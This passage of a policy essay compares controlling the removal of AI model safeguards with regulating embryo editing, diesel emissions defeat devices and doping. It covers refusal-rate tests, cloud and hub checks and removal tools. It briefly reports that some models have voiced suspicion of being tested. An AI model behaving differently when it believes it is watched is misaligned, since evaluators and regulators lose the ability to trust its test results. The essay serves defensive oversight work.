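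Suppose the original model refuses 98% of standard requests and 93% of natural ones, while the suspect model refuses 97% and 61%. The suspect's refusal rate falls by 36 percentage points and the original's by 5, so the excess fall is 31 points. With 500 requests in each of the four groups, the 99% margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The regulator can run both models on the same computer with identical requests, a much cleaner comparison than the engineers in the High Court case could make between cars.

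The regulator also needs separate tests of the model's abilities, such as sets of hacking or biology problems. A high score shows that the model has a dangerous ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the model might do better with other tools, more time or different instructions.

Some recent models have generated text expressing suspicion that they were being tested, although nobody had programmed them to look for tests. Good behaviour in such tests is therefore less reassuring.

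A model hub could use a short test as road authorities use remote sensing, to decide what to examine closely. Suppose the hub sends 50 harmful requests to each fine-tuned model whose original refuses 98% of them, and flags any model that refuses fewer than 46. If a model's refusal rate had not changed, the test would have about a 0.3% chance of flagging it. The hub could then send thousands of requests to each flagged model. This longer test would clear most of the models flagged by chance, but it would still flag models whose makers had weakened the safeguards by accident.

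A legislature could set a minimum refusal rate for a service as customers use it, which would avoid the dispute about purpose that divided the courts. As with the on-road NOx limit, the regulator would have to prove only that the service fell below the minimum, not that the company meant to cheat the test.

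## Controlling who can make the change

A child's genome may not show whether anybody edited it as an embryo, so a more careful test would not help much. Governments that ban germline editing therefore concentrate on the clinics, licences and funding that an editor needs.

Embryo editing builds on in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A doctor collects the mother's eggs, typically 10 to 20. An embryologist fertilises them and injects an editing tool, usually a version of CRISPR, which finds a chosen place in the DNA and changes it. The embryos then grow in the laboratory for five or six days before a doctor transfers one to the womb. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* cites an estimate by Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded an embryo-editing company, that the editing itself could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. But the procedure also requires an IVF laboratory,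 trained staff and willing parents, so a regulator can intervene at several points.

### The He Jiankui case

He Jiankui, an associate professor at a university in Shenzhen, tried with his team to create children resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene that helps the virus enter cells. Investigators from Guangdong province reported in January 2019 that he had organised and financed the project himself, according to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019). He assembled the team in June 2016. From March 2017 he used forged ethics approvals to recruit eight couples, each with an HIV-positive man and an HIV-negative woman. To get around other rules, he substituted healthy people's blood test results for the volunteers'. One couple dropped out, five did not conceive, and two women became pregnant. One had twin girls, and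 the other later had one child.

These controls relied on paperwork that an applicant could fake. A forged approval works only if nobody checks it with the ethics committee, and a false blood result works only if the clinic does not repeat the test. He also paid for the work himself, so no outside funder could ask questions.

The project became public because He Jiankui wanted to publish it. The journal *Nature* requires authors to enter clinical trials in a public register before they submit a paper. On 8 November 2018, He Jiankui posted a description of the trial on China's register, along with its supposed ethics approval and genetic data on the twins. MIT Technology Review found the documents and broke the news on 25 November in *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018). He Jiankui announced the births the next day. The register rejected his application because of gaps in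 the consent process and research design, and questions about funding, according to Sixth Tone's *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment*. This review could have stopped the project if clinics had needed a registration number before treating anyone, but it came too late because registration was a condition of publication.

China had no statute against embryo editing at the time, only ministry regulations from 2003. Prosecutors therefore charged He Jiankui and two colleagues with illegal medical practice, since none of them was qualified to work as a doctor. All three pleaded guilty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). One colleague received two years, and the other received an 18-month suspended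 sentence. The evidence Xinhua describes concerned the forged ethics certificate and the recruitment of the couples, which prosecutors could prove without testing the children.

Cook, in *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*, reports the legal commentator Shao Bowen's argument that the conviction stretched the law to signal zero tolerance. The charge also depended on the defendants' lack of medical qualifications, so prosecutors might have needed a different charge for a licensed doctor. Liu (2020), in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, considers the sentence light and notes that similar conduct could bring up to 10 years in the UK and 20 in France. China has since amended Article 336 of its criminal code to prohibit implanting an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. Prosecutors can use this provision against a qualified doctor, but they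 must now prove that somebody edited the embryo, which again will probably require laboratory records or witnesses.

### How national controls differ

The Oviedo Convention's ban on germline editing binds the states that ratify the convention, but those states need their own inspectors and courts to stop a clinic from breaking the ban.

In the UK, a laboratory needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to edit embryos for research. It must finish the work within the first 14 days of the embryo's development and then destroy the embryo. The authority prohibits the laboratory from transferring the embryo to a woman. Licensing gives the regulator a list of the laboratories that edit embryos openly, and a laboratory that breaks the rules risks losing its licence.

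The US control is less direct. Companies need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their plans before they start a clinical trial. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider to its annual spending bills that prevents the FDA from considering any trial involving edited embryos, so nobody can legally start one. The ban could lapse in any year that Congress leaves the rider out. It also depends on the FDA's authority over edited embryos, which is open to argument. Foong, summarising a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely, notes that embryo editing does not clearly fit the legal definition of a drug.

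Japan is replacing guidelines with criminal law. Under the guidelines, the government could do little more than publicise a breach, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's report on the revision of Japan's embryo research guidelines (2026). Parliament passed the law in July 2026, and it takes effect on 24 July 2027. Anyone who then implants an edited embryo in a person will face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. The ban also covers implantation in animals, unless the embryo has no chance of starting to form a placenta. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* adds that the law extends to embryos made with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells.

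Laboratories may still edit embryos for research. The text of the law, which Japan's health ministry and two other government bodies (2026) circulated to local authorities, requires them to account for those embryos:

1. Before making, acquiring or using edited embryos, the laboratory files a plan that states their number and purpose.
2. It then waits 60 days, during which ministers can order it to change or abandon the plan.
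3. It keeps records of what happens to the embryos, and reports any that it transfers, exports, discards or loses.
4. Officials can demand further reports, inspect the premises and question staff.

An inspector can compare the number of embryos made with the number discarded or still frozen, and a missing embryo would be a reason to investigate. Prosecutors can also act without proving that anyone implanted an embryo. Editing embryos without filing a plan, or after filing a false one, carries up to a year in prison, and failing to keep proper records carries a fine of up to 500,000 yen.

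The inspection powers apply only to laboratories that have reported their work, so officials cannot use them against a secret one. Lawmakers addressed this weakness in a resolution attached to the bill. The resolution asks the government to take tip-offs about unreported or illegal work and to cooperate with criminal investigators where necessary, according to the health ministry's outline of the law (2026).

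The 75 national prohibitions in the 2020 policy survey include bans in guidelines as well as statutes. The same survey found less agreement on editing embryos purely for research, which 23 countries prohibited and 11 explicitly permitted. An older survey of 39 countries, cited by Liu, listed China, India, Ireland and Japan as relying on guidelines. China and Japan have since passed criminal bans, a change that a count of prohibitions would not show.

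### Companies looking for permissive countries

In 2025, journalists reported that three American start-ups were interested in using embryo editing to produce children. The best funded appears to be Preventive, whose backers include the chief executives of OpenAI and Coinbase, Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reports that Preventive's executives said privately that they had identified an interested couple with a genetic disease. The company was also looking for places that allow embryo editing, and Undark reports that the United Arab Emirates was one possibility. Preventive says it aims to find out whether the technology can correct devastating genetic conditions safely and responsibly.

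A co-founder of the second company, Bootstrap Bio, said it was considering testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a Honduran economic zone known for loose regulation of clinical studies. The third, Manhattan Genomics, campaigned to revise the US rider. It closed in March 2026 because of what its co-founder Cathy Tie called "co-founder conflict", so its closure is not evidence that the controls worked. Tie has since started Origin Genomics, which has similar aims and has promised to operate only in the United States and follow US rules.

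These companies' search for foreign sites suggests that they take the US ban seriously, but also that they may be able to avoid it. Patients already travel for another technique that the United States prohibits, "three-person IVF", meant to prevent certain inherited diseases. According to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), an investigation by the news site STAT found that clinics in countries without regulation now offer it routinely. A government could make it a crime for its citizens to have an embryo edited abroad. But once the family returned home, investigators would have the child's genome, while the clinic's records would be in a country with little reason to hand them over.

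Owners of the technology can also limit its use. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that licenses several CRISPR technologies, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. Non-profit institutions and government agencies do not need a written licence for internal research. A company hoping to sell embryo editing openly would risk a patent lawsuit if it ignored these terms, but a secret clinic would be much harder to sue.

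### Why there are so few known cases

The three children from He Jiankui's experiment are the only publicly known births from edited embryos. This could mean that bans work, that few people have wanted or been able to edit an embryo, or that others have done so secretly.

Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo, which is easier than editing one. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve couples who would almost certainly pass the disorder to every embryo. Demand for editing could be much larger if it could raise intelligence, as Bootstrap Bio hopes, but experts doubt it would work for traits that involve so many genes.

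The technology has also been unreliable. In one 2020 study, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in unintended places. Newer base editors change individual DNA letters without cutting through both strands, which leaves less room for error. In 2026, Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University released a study of base editing in human embryos. A related conference abstract reported high efficiency and precision, but Egli cautioned that researchers had not extensively tested base editors in human embryos. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, calls the work exciting but wants a temporary moratorium on heritable editing.

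More precise editing would not eliminate mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells end up with different edits. A laboratory can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it cannot be sure that the rest are healthy. Three scientific societies estimated in 2025 that it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks of germline editing.

Secret cases are possible. He Jiankui kept his project from the public for about 20 months after he began recruiting, even though it involved eight couples and staff at more than one institution. Parents and a clinic who wanted only a healthy child would have no reason to register a trial. But low demand and unreliable tools seem enough to explain most of the scarcity of known cases so far. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had worked in the field for six years, told Undark that he saw no sign of anyone trying to take embryo editing into clinics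 until several companies appeared in 2025. The bans therefore had few determined opponents before then, so their record is little evidence of how well they will stop companies with money and better tools.

### What someone needs to fine-tune a model

A government could try to control safeguard removal in the same way, by identifying what people need to do it and who supplies those things. Fine-tuning requires the model's weights, computing power, training data and some skill.

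| Requirement | Small open-weight model | Largest open-weight models | Who could check the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Free download | Free download | The model hub or developer |
| Computing power | A good home computer | Usually rented machines | The cloud company |
| Data | A few examples, or none with some methods | The same | A fine-tuning service, if the customer uses one |
| Skill | Free software does most of the work | Experience of running a model across many chips | Nobody, unless the person hires help |

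Computing power is the most promising place for a check, but only for large models. The main constraint is memory, because a computer has to hold the weights while it works on them:

memory for weights ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes, the memory of 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training all the weights can take about eight times as much memory, because the computer also has to store how each weight should change. Methods that train only a small part of the model need little more memory than the weights themselves take up, and compression reduces this further.

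Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that misuse of the largest open models is therefore concentrated among well-resourced groups. The Chinese developer Z.ai co-wrote the framework and releases such models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The memory figures support the conclusion for people who own only a home computer, but anyone with a credit card may be able to rent enough chips for an hour.

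### Checks by cloud companies

A cloud company could verify the identity of every customer who rents enough chips to hold a very large model. Most of these customers are businesses and universities that already have contracts and pay by invoice, so the extra burden would be small.

Checking only customers who use a great deal of computing would not work. By the estimate used earlier for the EU's threshold, fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on one million tokens takes at most

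6 × 10¹² × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

A modern AI chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish the work in about four hours. If the work were divided perfectly among 32 chips, it would take about eight minutes, and the customer would spend more time copying the weights to the rented machines than training. A rule would have to depend on how many chips a customer rents at once, and it would also cover a very large number of legitimate jobs.

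With an identity check, the cloud company learns who rented the machines, but not what they did with them. The company can see the number of chips, the hours and the payment. To learn that a customer was removing safeguards, it would have to look at the customer's files or programs, which many customers pay to keep private. The check would mainly deter people who fear that investigators could later trace an altered model to their account. A customer could also choose a country with looser rules, like the start-ups looking at Honduras and the United Arab Emirates, and would not need to travel there.

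### Checks by fine-tuning services

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can do more, because it receives the training data and carries out the training. Besides testing each new model, it can verify the customer's identity and screen the data, although Qi and colleagues' experiments show that it should not rely on screening alone. Identity checks would make it harder for a customer to return under another name after the company closes their account.

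The company's control also depends on who keeps the altered weights. If they stay on the company's servers, as they do for closed models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the company can keep testing the model and withdraw it. A service for open-weight models may let customers download the result, after which the company has no more control than the original developer. The service could require more identification from customers who want to download the most capable models. If the model is small, a customer who dislikes these conditions can modify it on their own computer.

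Customer checks are also less forgiving for AI models than for embryos. Suppose they stop 95% of attempts and 50 people try. On average, two or three will succeed. If these were attempts to edit embryos, the checks would have prevented more than 45 illegal procedures. With an AI model, the chance that at least one person succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%,

and that person can publish the altered weights for everyone else.

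Most people who download the weights of the largest models could not run them on their own computers. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. They would have to rent machines or use a company that runs the model for them. That company could refuse to host versions with known file hashes, or test a customer's model before making it available to others. These checks would not affect small models, which people can alter and run on their own computers.

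## Acting against those who sell or share the means

The owner of a diesel truck can disable its emission controls in a private garage, much as the user of a small AI model can remove its safeguards at home. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has therefore concentrated on the companies that make and sell the tools for disabling the controls. Aftermarket tampering resembles safeguard removal more closely than embryo editing or doping does, because there are many owners, ready-made software makes most of the changes, and the vehicle was legal when its maker sold it.

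### How the trade works

Mechanics call the practice "deleting and tuning", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025). Deleting means removing or blocking parts of the pollution controls. The truck's onboard diagnostic system would normally detect this and turn on a warning light. Tuning reprograms that system so it no longer reports a fault.

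Owners tamper with emissions controls to gain power, improve mileage, or avoid an expensive repair. If a driver ignores the warning from a faulty system, the truck may shut down or slow to five miles an hour, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *DOJ, EPA Clarify Stance on Diesel Vehicles Under the CAA*. Some customers therefore see the controls as the problem and the mechanic as the person who fixes it.

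The Clean Air Act prohibits owners and mechanics from knowingly disabling an emission control. It separately prohibits companies from making, selling or installing a part if "a principal effect" of the part is to defeat a control and the company knows, or should know, that buyers will use it that way. The EPA can therefore build a case from the product, its advertising and the sales records, without finding an altered vehicle.

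### Why the EPA pursued sellers

In its tampering policy, EPA (2020) said it generally focuses civil cases on companies that make or sell defeat devices, companies that alter commercial fleets, and workshops that routinely remove emissions controls. State governments have done more to address demand. Some prohibit driving, selling or registering an altered vehicle.

One investigation of a large seller can cover as many violations as a quarter of a million investigations of drivers. Aaron Rudolf, a North Carolina businessman, was connected to the sale or installation of more than 250,000 devices between 2014 and 2019 (Guillén, 2026, *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*). The EPA estimated in 2020 that owners had removed the controls from about 550,000 diesel pickups, and it could never have pursued more than a small fraction of those owners.

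Penalties also add up faster against sellers. In 2020 the maximum was $4,819 for each device sold, and the same for each vehicle that an individual altered. Performance Diesel, a company that had sold at least 5,549 illegal products, could have faced a maximum of about

5,549 × $4,819 ≈ $26.7 million.

One seller agreed to pay $1.1 million because it could not afford more, according to the EPA's *Aftermarket Defeat Devices and Tampering are Illegal and Undermine Vehicle Emissions Controls* (2020). Another seller, Punch It Performance, allegedly moved property and money to individual defendants after the EPA notified it of the case. Some of these defendants had to sell personal assets to help pay the $850,000 penalty. The settlement also required the defendants to surrender the computer code for the illegal products.

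The EPA made defeat devices a national priority for the fiscal years 2020 to 2023. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* gives these results:

| | Civil cases | Criminal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases completed | 172 | 17 |
| Penalties | $55.5 million | $5.6 million |
| Other results | Orders to stop selling | 54 months of prison in total, $1.2 million in restitution and $438,000 in environmental projects |

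The civil penalties average about $320,000 a case. The EPA had resolved just over 70 cases in the five years to December 2020, so the pace rose considerably. But these figures measure the EPA's activity, and a fall in the number of altered trucks would be better evidence that the initiative worked.

Many sellers labelled their products "competition only", claiming that buyers would use them only on race tracks. The EPA replied that hundreds of thousands of pickups had lost their emissions controls, far more than were being raced, and that the sellers could not produce evidence of who used the devices. The EPA does not usually act against a company that, before selling a part, has documented a "reasonable basis", such as emissions tests, for concluding that the part will not increase pollution.

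### What COBB Tuning had to change

COBB Tuning, a Texas company, sold more than 81,000 tuners (devices that reprogram a vehicle's computer) and 8,400 exhaust pipes for petrol cars from 2015. In September 2024 it settled a civil case with the EPA and the Justice Department. According to EPA's *COBB Tuning Products, LLC Clean Air Act Settlement*, the company may still sell tuners, but only those that California's regulator has approved. It must also:

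- remove the features that disable emission controls from its custom tuning software and, where possible, force customers' copies to update
- destroy its remaining defeat devices, and keep the designs and code out of other companies' hands
- end technical support and refuse warranty claims for these products, and instruct its dealers to do the same
- remove any mention of defeating emission controls from its marketing
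- tell dealers and known customers that the products are illegal
- train its staff, offer to buy back employees' own devices, and make its officers give up theirs.

The penalty was $2.9 million, again limited by what the company could pay, or about $33 per product, which is almost certainly less than COBB earned on each one. The other terms probably matter more, because they stop future sales and make the existing products harder to use. The forced update reaches devices that customers already own, but only because COBB's software still connects to COBB. A model's weights, by contrast, run without any contact with the developer once downloaded.

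### Marketplaces and platforms

In 2023 the government tried to hold eBay responsible for its users' sales. The Justice Department said eBay had sold, offered or caused the sale of more than 343,000 defeat devices. The case also covered pesticides and paint removers. E&E News' *Judge dismisses EPA lawsuit against eBay* reports that billions of dollars in fines were at stake.

A federal judge in New York dismissed the government's case against eBay in September 2024. The law professor Eric Goldman explains the judge's two reasons in *eBay Isn't Liable for Merchants' Sales of Items That Violate Environmental Laws*. First, eBay had not sold the items, because it neither possessed nor owned them, and it had not caused their sale by recommending products, ranking search results or sending coupons. Second, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service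 as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Goldman notes that Section 230 would not have protected eBay from a federal criminal charge. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in April 2025, so the dismissal stands (Sidley, *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay*, 2025).

A platform that takes a more active part has less protection. EZ Lynk sells a device that plugs into a vehicle, along with an app and an online library of tuning files written by other people. Some of these files disable emission controls. A trial judge decided that the system was a defeat device but that Section 230 protected EZ Lynk because it hadn't written the files. In August 2025 the Second Circuit reversed the immunity decision in *US v. EZ Lynk*, holding that the company, if the allegations were true, had "directly and materially contributed to" creating the illegal files.

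Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025) lists the allegations that mattered: that EZ Lynk had shown its system to at least two makers of such files before launch, that it helped run a forum where users discussed disabling controls, and that its staff joined online discussions about doing so. EZ Lynk could still dispute these allegations when the case went back to the trial court.

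In 2026 the government sought evidence from users by subpoenaing Apple, Google, Amazon and Walmart for personal data on at least 100,000 people who had used or bought the product, according to PPC Land's *DOJ demands Apple, Google and Amazon unmask 100,000 car app users*. Privacy advocates objected to the scale. A case against a supplier can therefore intrude on the privacy of many customers, even if the government does not intend to penalise them.

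### How criminal enforcement ended

In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for conspiring to disable the emission controls on diesel trucks. A Wyoming senator had asked for the pardon and called the prosecution "weaponized". On 21 January 2026 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered federal prosecutors to stop bringing criminal cases over defeat devices and to drop those under way. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and over 20 investigations. The department said it would still pursue civil cases "when appropriate" (Guillén 2026, *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*).

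The legal justification came from an appeal by Tracy Coiteux, co-owner of a repair business in Washington state. She and her husband routinely told employees to remove pollution controls and reprogram the diagnostic systems, according to the trial court, the Western District of Washington (2024). A jury convicted her of conspiracy and 11 other violations, and the judge sentenced her to four years of probation and a $10,000 fine.

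The Clean Air Act makes it a crime to tamper with a "monitoring device or method required to be maintained or followed" under the Act. Coiteux's lawyers argued that this did not cover a truck's diagnostic system:

1. The Act requires manufacturers to install diagnostic systems in some vehicles but does not require anyone to maintain them.
2. A diagnostic system detects faults in the controls and does not measure the exhaust, so it is not a monitoring device in the sense that Congress intended for factories and power stations.
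3. The Act's provisions on criminal referrals and payments to informants leave out the part that covers vehicles.
4. The government had treated tampering as a civil matter for nearly three decades, so the defendant lacked fair notice that it was a crime.

Arnold & Porter's lawyers also find it odd that, under the government's reading, reprogramming the warning light would be a felony, while removing the pollution controls, which does the actual harm, would bring only a civil penalty.

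The EPA's own lawyers disagreed, arguing in an internal memo that CBS News reviewed that the law requires people to maintain these systems in "multiple respects", because Congress wanted vehicles to meet emission limits in everyday use as well as when new. Trial judges in Missouri and Virginia had also accepted the government's reading, citing the decision in Coiteux's case.

The government dismissed her case while the appeal was pending, as Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026) reports, so no appeals court ruled on the argument. Another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, upheld a tampering conviction in February 2026, but the defendant there had not challenged it on these grounds. A future administration could therefore return to the old interpretation. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) notes that the time limit for prosecution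 is five years, longer than one presidential term.

*Meet the Clean Air Act pardon crusaders* (Guillén, 2026) reports that after Lake's pardon, other people lobbied for the same treatment. In July 2026 Trump pardoned nine more people, including Rudolf and a seller of more than 14,000 devices who had kept selling after a 2015 EPA warning. In March a court had released Rudolf's company from probation and its remaining criminal fines, according to the company's lawyers at Sidley.

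Criminal cases had made up only about 9% of the EPA's initiative, so most enforcement could in principle continue without them. But losing them probably has a disproportionate effect, because sellers who cannot pay, or who hide their assets, have more reason to fear prison than a larger civil penalty.

### The industry's case

The Specialty Equipment Market Association (SEMA), a trade group with more than 7,000 member companies, welcomed the January order and called it an end to "overly harsh penalties" for violations that civil enforcement already covers (SEMA, 2026). But it also said that federal law clearly prohibits tampering, and warned members that a later administration might prosecute.

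Savage (2025), an environmental lawyer, told a House committee that prosecutors had distorted the law to target small businesses and individuals. Some of those convicted say they were helping people who could not afford to repair their pollution controls, or that they did not know their work was illegal.

The complaint about the law is the strongest part of this case, because prosecutors had stretched an old provision to cover software, just as Chinese prosecutors used a law on illegal medical practice against He Jiankui. The complaint about small businesses is weaker, since several of the people pardoned had sold thousands of devices. The EPA started its initiative during Trump's first term, so this was not a campaign by one political party.

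### When many users resent a ban

Officials ended criminal enforcement of the tampering ban with a memo, although Congress had not repealed the ban. They had a sympathetic group to help: the hundreds of thousands of owners who had bought defeat devices and the many more who disliked paying for repairs. More people breathe the pollution, but each is harmed only a little and cannot trace that harm to a particular truck.

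A ban on removing safeguards could create similar resentment. People who mainly want a model to stop refusing harmless questions may see its safeguards as a fault. They would notice the ban whenever a refusal got in their way, but not when the ban prevented an attack. Legislators could reduce the resentment by providing a lawful way to stop refusals of harmless questions.

Since the criminal cases ended, US officials have made lawful ways to repair and modify vehicles easier to find. The EPA confirmed in 2026 that anyone may temporarily override emission controls to repair a vehicle if they restore them afterwards. In July it also approved SEMA's testing programme as a way for companies to document that a part does not increase emissions. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks these steps add little to the existing policy.

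The equivalent for AI would be to let people train a model to answer more harmless questions, as long as it still refused a defined set of dangerous ones. A publisher could run an approved test before uploading the model and keep the results, much as a parts maker keeps its emissions test results. This would protect careful hobbyists and give fewer people a reason to oppose the ban. A legislature should also define any criminal offence explicitly, so that prosecutors do not have to adapt one written for another purpose.

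### Where a model hub would fit

The vehicle cases suggest that a hub's legal position would depend on how much it does for the people who upload altered models.

| Role | Vehicle case | Result | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes and sells the product | COBB Tuning | Civil penalty and an end to illegal sales | A person who publishes an altered model or a removal tool |
| Runs a platform and allegedly helps to create illegal files | EZ Lynk | No immunity at the first stage of the case | A hub that works with the makers of altered models |
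| Runs a general marketplace | eBay | Case dismissed | A hub that only stores and lists what users upload |

A hub keeps the model files on its own servers, whereas eBay never possessed the exhaust pipes sold on its site. But a hub usually gives the files away, so a ban on "selling" might not apply. A ban on supplying or hosting altered models would avoid the questions of possession and sale. Section 230 could still protect an American hub from civil claims over its users' uploads, unless Congress made an exception. The UK took a middle course on AI models that generate child abuse images by exempting hosts that act promptly once they know about a file.

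For now, hubs mostly apply their own rules. Hugging Face's ban on harmful models depends on what a model was designed for, which gives publishers a reason to change the description rather than the model. Sellers of defeat devices did the same when they labelled their products "competition only". A test of the model's behaviour would be harder to avoid by relabelling.

Developers could also prohibit safeguard removal in their licences and ask hubs to take down models that break the terms. This gives a hub a simple reason to act, but it relies on the developer to enforce the licence, and the developer may not want to spend money suing hobbyists. Many developers have no such term to enforce because they use standard open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let anyone modify and share the model. A licence also has little effect on an anonymous uploader the developer cannot find.

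### What removal from a hub can achieve

Anyone with a copy of a deleted 8-billion-parameter model can upload it again in about 21 minutes at 100 megabits a second. Changing one weight gets it past a block based on file hashes.

Removal can still greatly reduce how long people can find the model. Suppose the hub takes an average time t to find and delete each copy, and a new copy appears after an average time r. The share of time for which the model is available is then

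t / (t + r).

If the hub takes ten days to delete each copy and a new one appears a day after each deletion, the model is available 91% of the time and the deletions have almost no effect. If the hub takes two hours, the model is available 8% of the time. Testing every model before publication would reduce this further. These figures apply only to that hub, since people could still look for the model elsewhere.

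### The dispute over whether distribution can be controlled

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (August 2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the United States could enforce a ban on open-weight models that fail a government safety assessment. To use one, people would have to download the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on a cloud company's servers, and US law can reach both. A banned model might remain available on hidden websites, but most companies and ordinary users would not look for it there. MacCarthy compares this with bans on guns and child abuse images, which governments enforce although some people break them.

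The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, disagrees. He argues that people around the world can share weights within minutes of their publication, so an American ban would stop law-abiding companies and researchers from using them, while malicious users abroad would still download them. MacCarthy partly agrees, acknowledging that American law cannot easily reach foreign servers, companies and customers, and proposes cooperation between governments, particularly the United States and China.

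Each argument is stronger for a different kind of harm. Making an altered model harder to find could prevent much of the harm caused by large numbers of casual users, such as people making fraudulent messages or fake intimate images, even if thousands of people still obtained it. But if the danger is that one capable group will use a model to develop a biological weapon, a single copy on a foreign server is enough. In both cases, controls on cloud companies matter only for models too large to run at home.

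A ban on safeguard removal is also harder to enforce through hubs than the ban MacCarthy proposes. Hubs can remove every version of a model if the government prohibits it altogether, but if the government prohibits only altered versions, the original stays available and anyone with a free removal tool can make a new altered copy. Hubs would also have to act against the tools, which are small programs that are easy to copy. A ban on the tools would need exceptions because safety researchers use similar methods to study how refusals work.

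Governments can sometimes act against suppliers based abroad. EZ Lynk is based in the Cayman Islands, but it sought American customers and relied on American app stores and retailers, so the US government could sue it and demand records from the companies it used. A foreign hub that sells subscriptions to Americans or rents servers from an American cloud company could face similar pressure. But volunteers who share weights directly between their own computers have no sales to block or company to fine.

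## Using witnesses, records and stored samples

Like the EPA in its cases against sellers of defeat devices, anti-doping investigators can rely on records, even when an athlete has passed every drug test. The World Anti-Doping Code lets them prove a violation by "any reliable means", including testimony, emails and bank records. WADA's *2019 ADRV Report* uses the term "non-analytical" for violations other than the presence of a prohibited substance. These include refusing a test, so the number of non-analytical violations does not measure how many cases depended on witnesses.

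### The US Postal Service cycling team

Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in a row, mostly with the US Postal Service team. Laboratories reported cortisone in his urine in 1999 and a suspicious EPO result in 2001, but neither led to a ban. His lawyers claimed that he had passed 500 to 600 drug tests. USADA's *Reasoned Decision of the United States Anti-Doping Agency on Disqualification and Ineligibility* counts fewer than 60 tests by USADA and about 215 by the UCI, and some of the UCI's tests probably only measured blood values. Riders also hid from testers, and one recalled that the team usually had an hour's warning.

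The investigation began with a different cyclist, Kayle Leogrande, whom USADA had banned for using EPO despite having no positive test. Tips about his suppliers led investigators towards Armstrong's former teammate Floyd Landis, who met USADA's chief executive in April 2010. USADA mostly held back until federal prosecutors dropped their own inquiry in February 2012, then interviewed most of its witnesses between mid-March and mid-June. *Statement From USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart Regarding The U.S. Postal Service* reports that 26 people gave sworn testimony, including 15 riders.

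USADA also obtained the accounts of a Swiss company controlled by Michele Ferrari, a doctor who organised the doping. The accounts showed that Armstrong had paid more than $1 million. Emails showed the two men working together at a time when Armstrong said they had no professional relationship.

Armstrong's lawyers alleged that USADA had offered to let riders keep their careers if they implicated him. A witness who expects a shorter ban has a reason to exaggerate, and nobody cross-examined these witnesses because Armstrong declined a hearing. But the evidence from payments and emails did not depend on the riders' honesty, and 11 former teammates gave evidence.

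USADA banned Armstrong for life and annulled his results from August 1998 on. Six active riders accepted bans, and USADA lists five suspended staff: the team director, the trainer and three doctors. The case led to sanctions against at least 12 people.

### Operation Aderlass

After laboratories learned in 2004 to detect transfusions of another person's blood, some athletes began storing and reinfusing their own. There is still no direct test for this, according to *American College of Sports Medicine Expert Consensus Statement* (Lewis, Mørkeberg and colleagues, 2025). The athlete biological passport can reveal it indirectly. But according to a headline in Cyclingnews' *'More chapters to be written' in Operation Aderlass, says state prosecutor*, cycling team manager Jim Ochowicz said there were no red flags in the passport of Stefan Denifl, who later confessed to blood doping.

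Denifl was a client of Mark Schmidt, a doctor in Erfurt, Germany. LG München II's *Zur Strafbarkeit eines Mediziners wegen Blutdopings* (2021), the judgment of a Munich court, describes how Schmidt avoided leaving evidence. He took payment in cash, used an unregistered Slovenian phone and gave every athlete a code name. He or a helper collected supplies abroad in person, so no parcels came to his address. Three of his four helpers did not know the others were involved.

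Schmidt still had to trust his clients. In January 2019 one of them, the Austrian skier Johannes Dürr, described his own blood doping in a German television documentary. The next month, police raided premises in Erfurt and at the Nordic skiing world championships in Austria and seized blood bags. The court convicted Schmidt and all four helpers. Reuters reports that he had assisted at least 23 athletes from eight countries. The Sports Integrity Initiative, a news site, had counted 22 sanctioned athletes by 2022.

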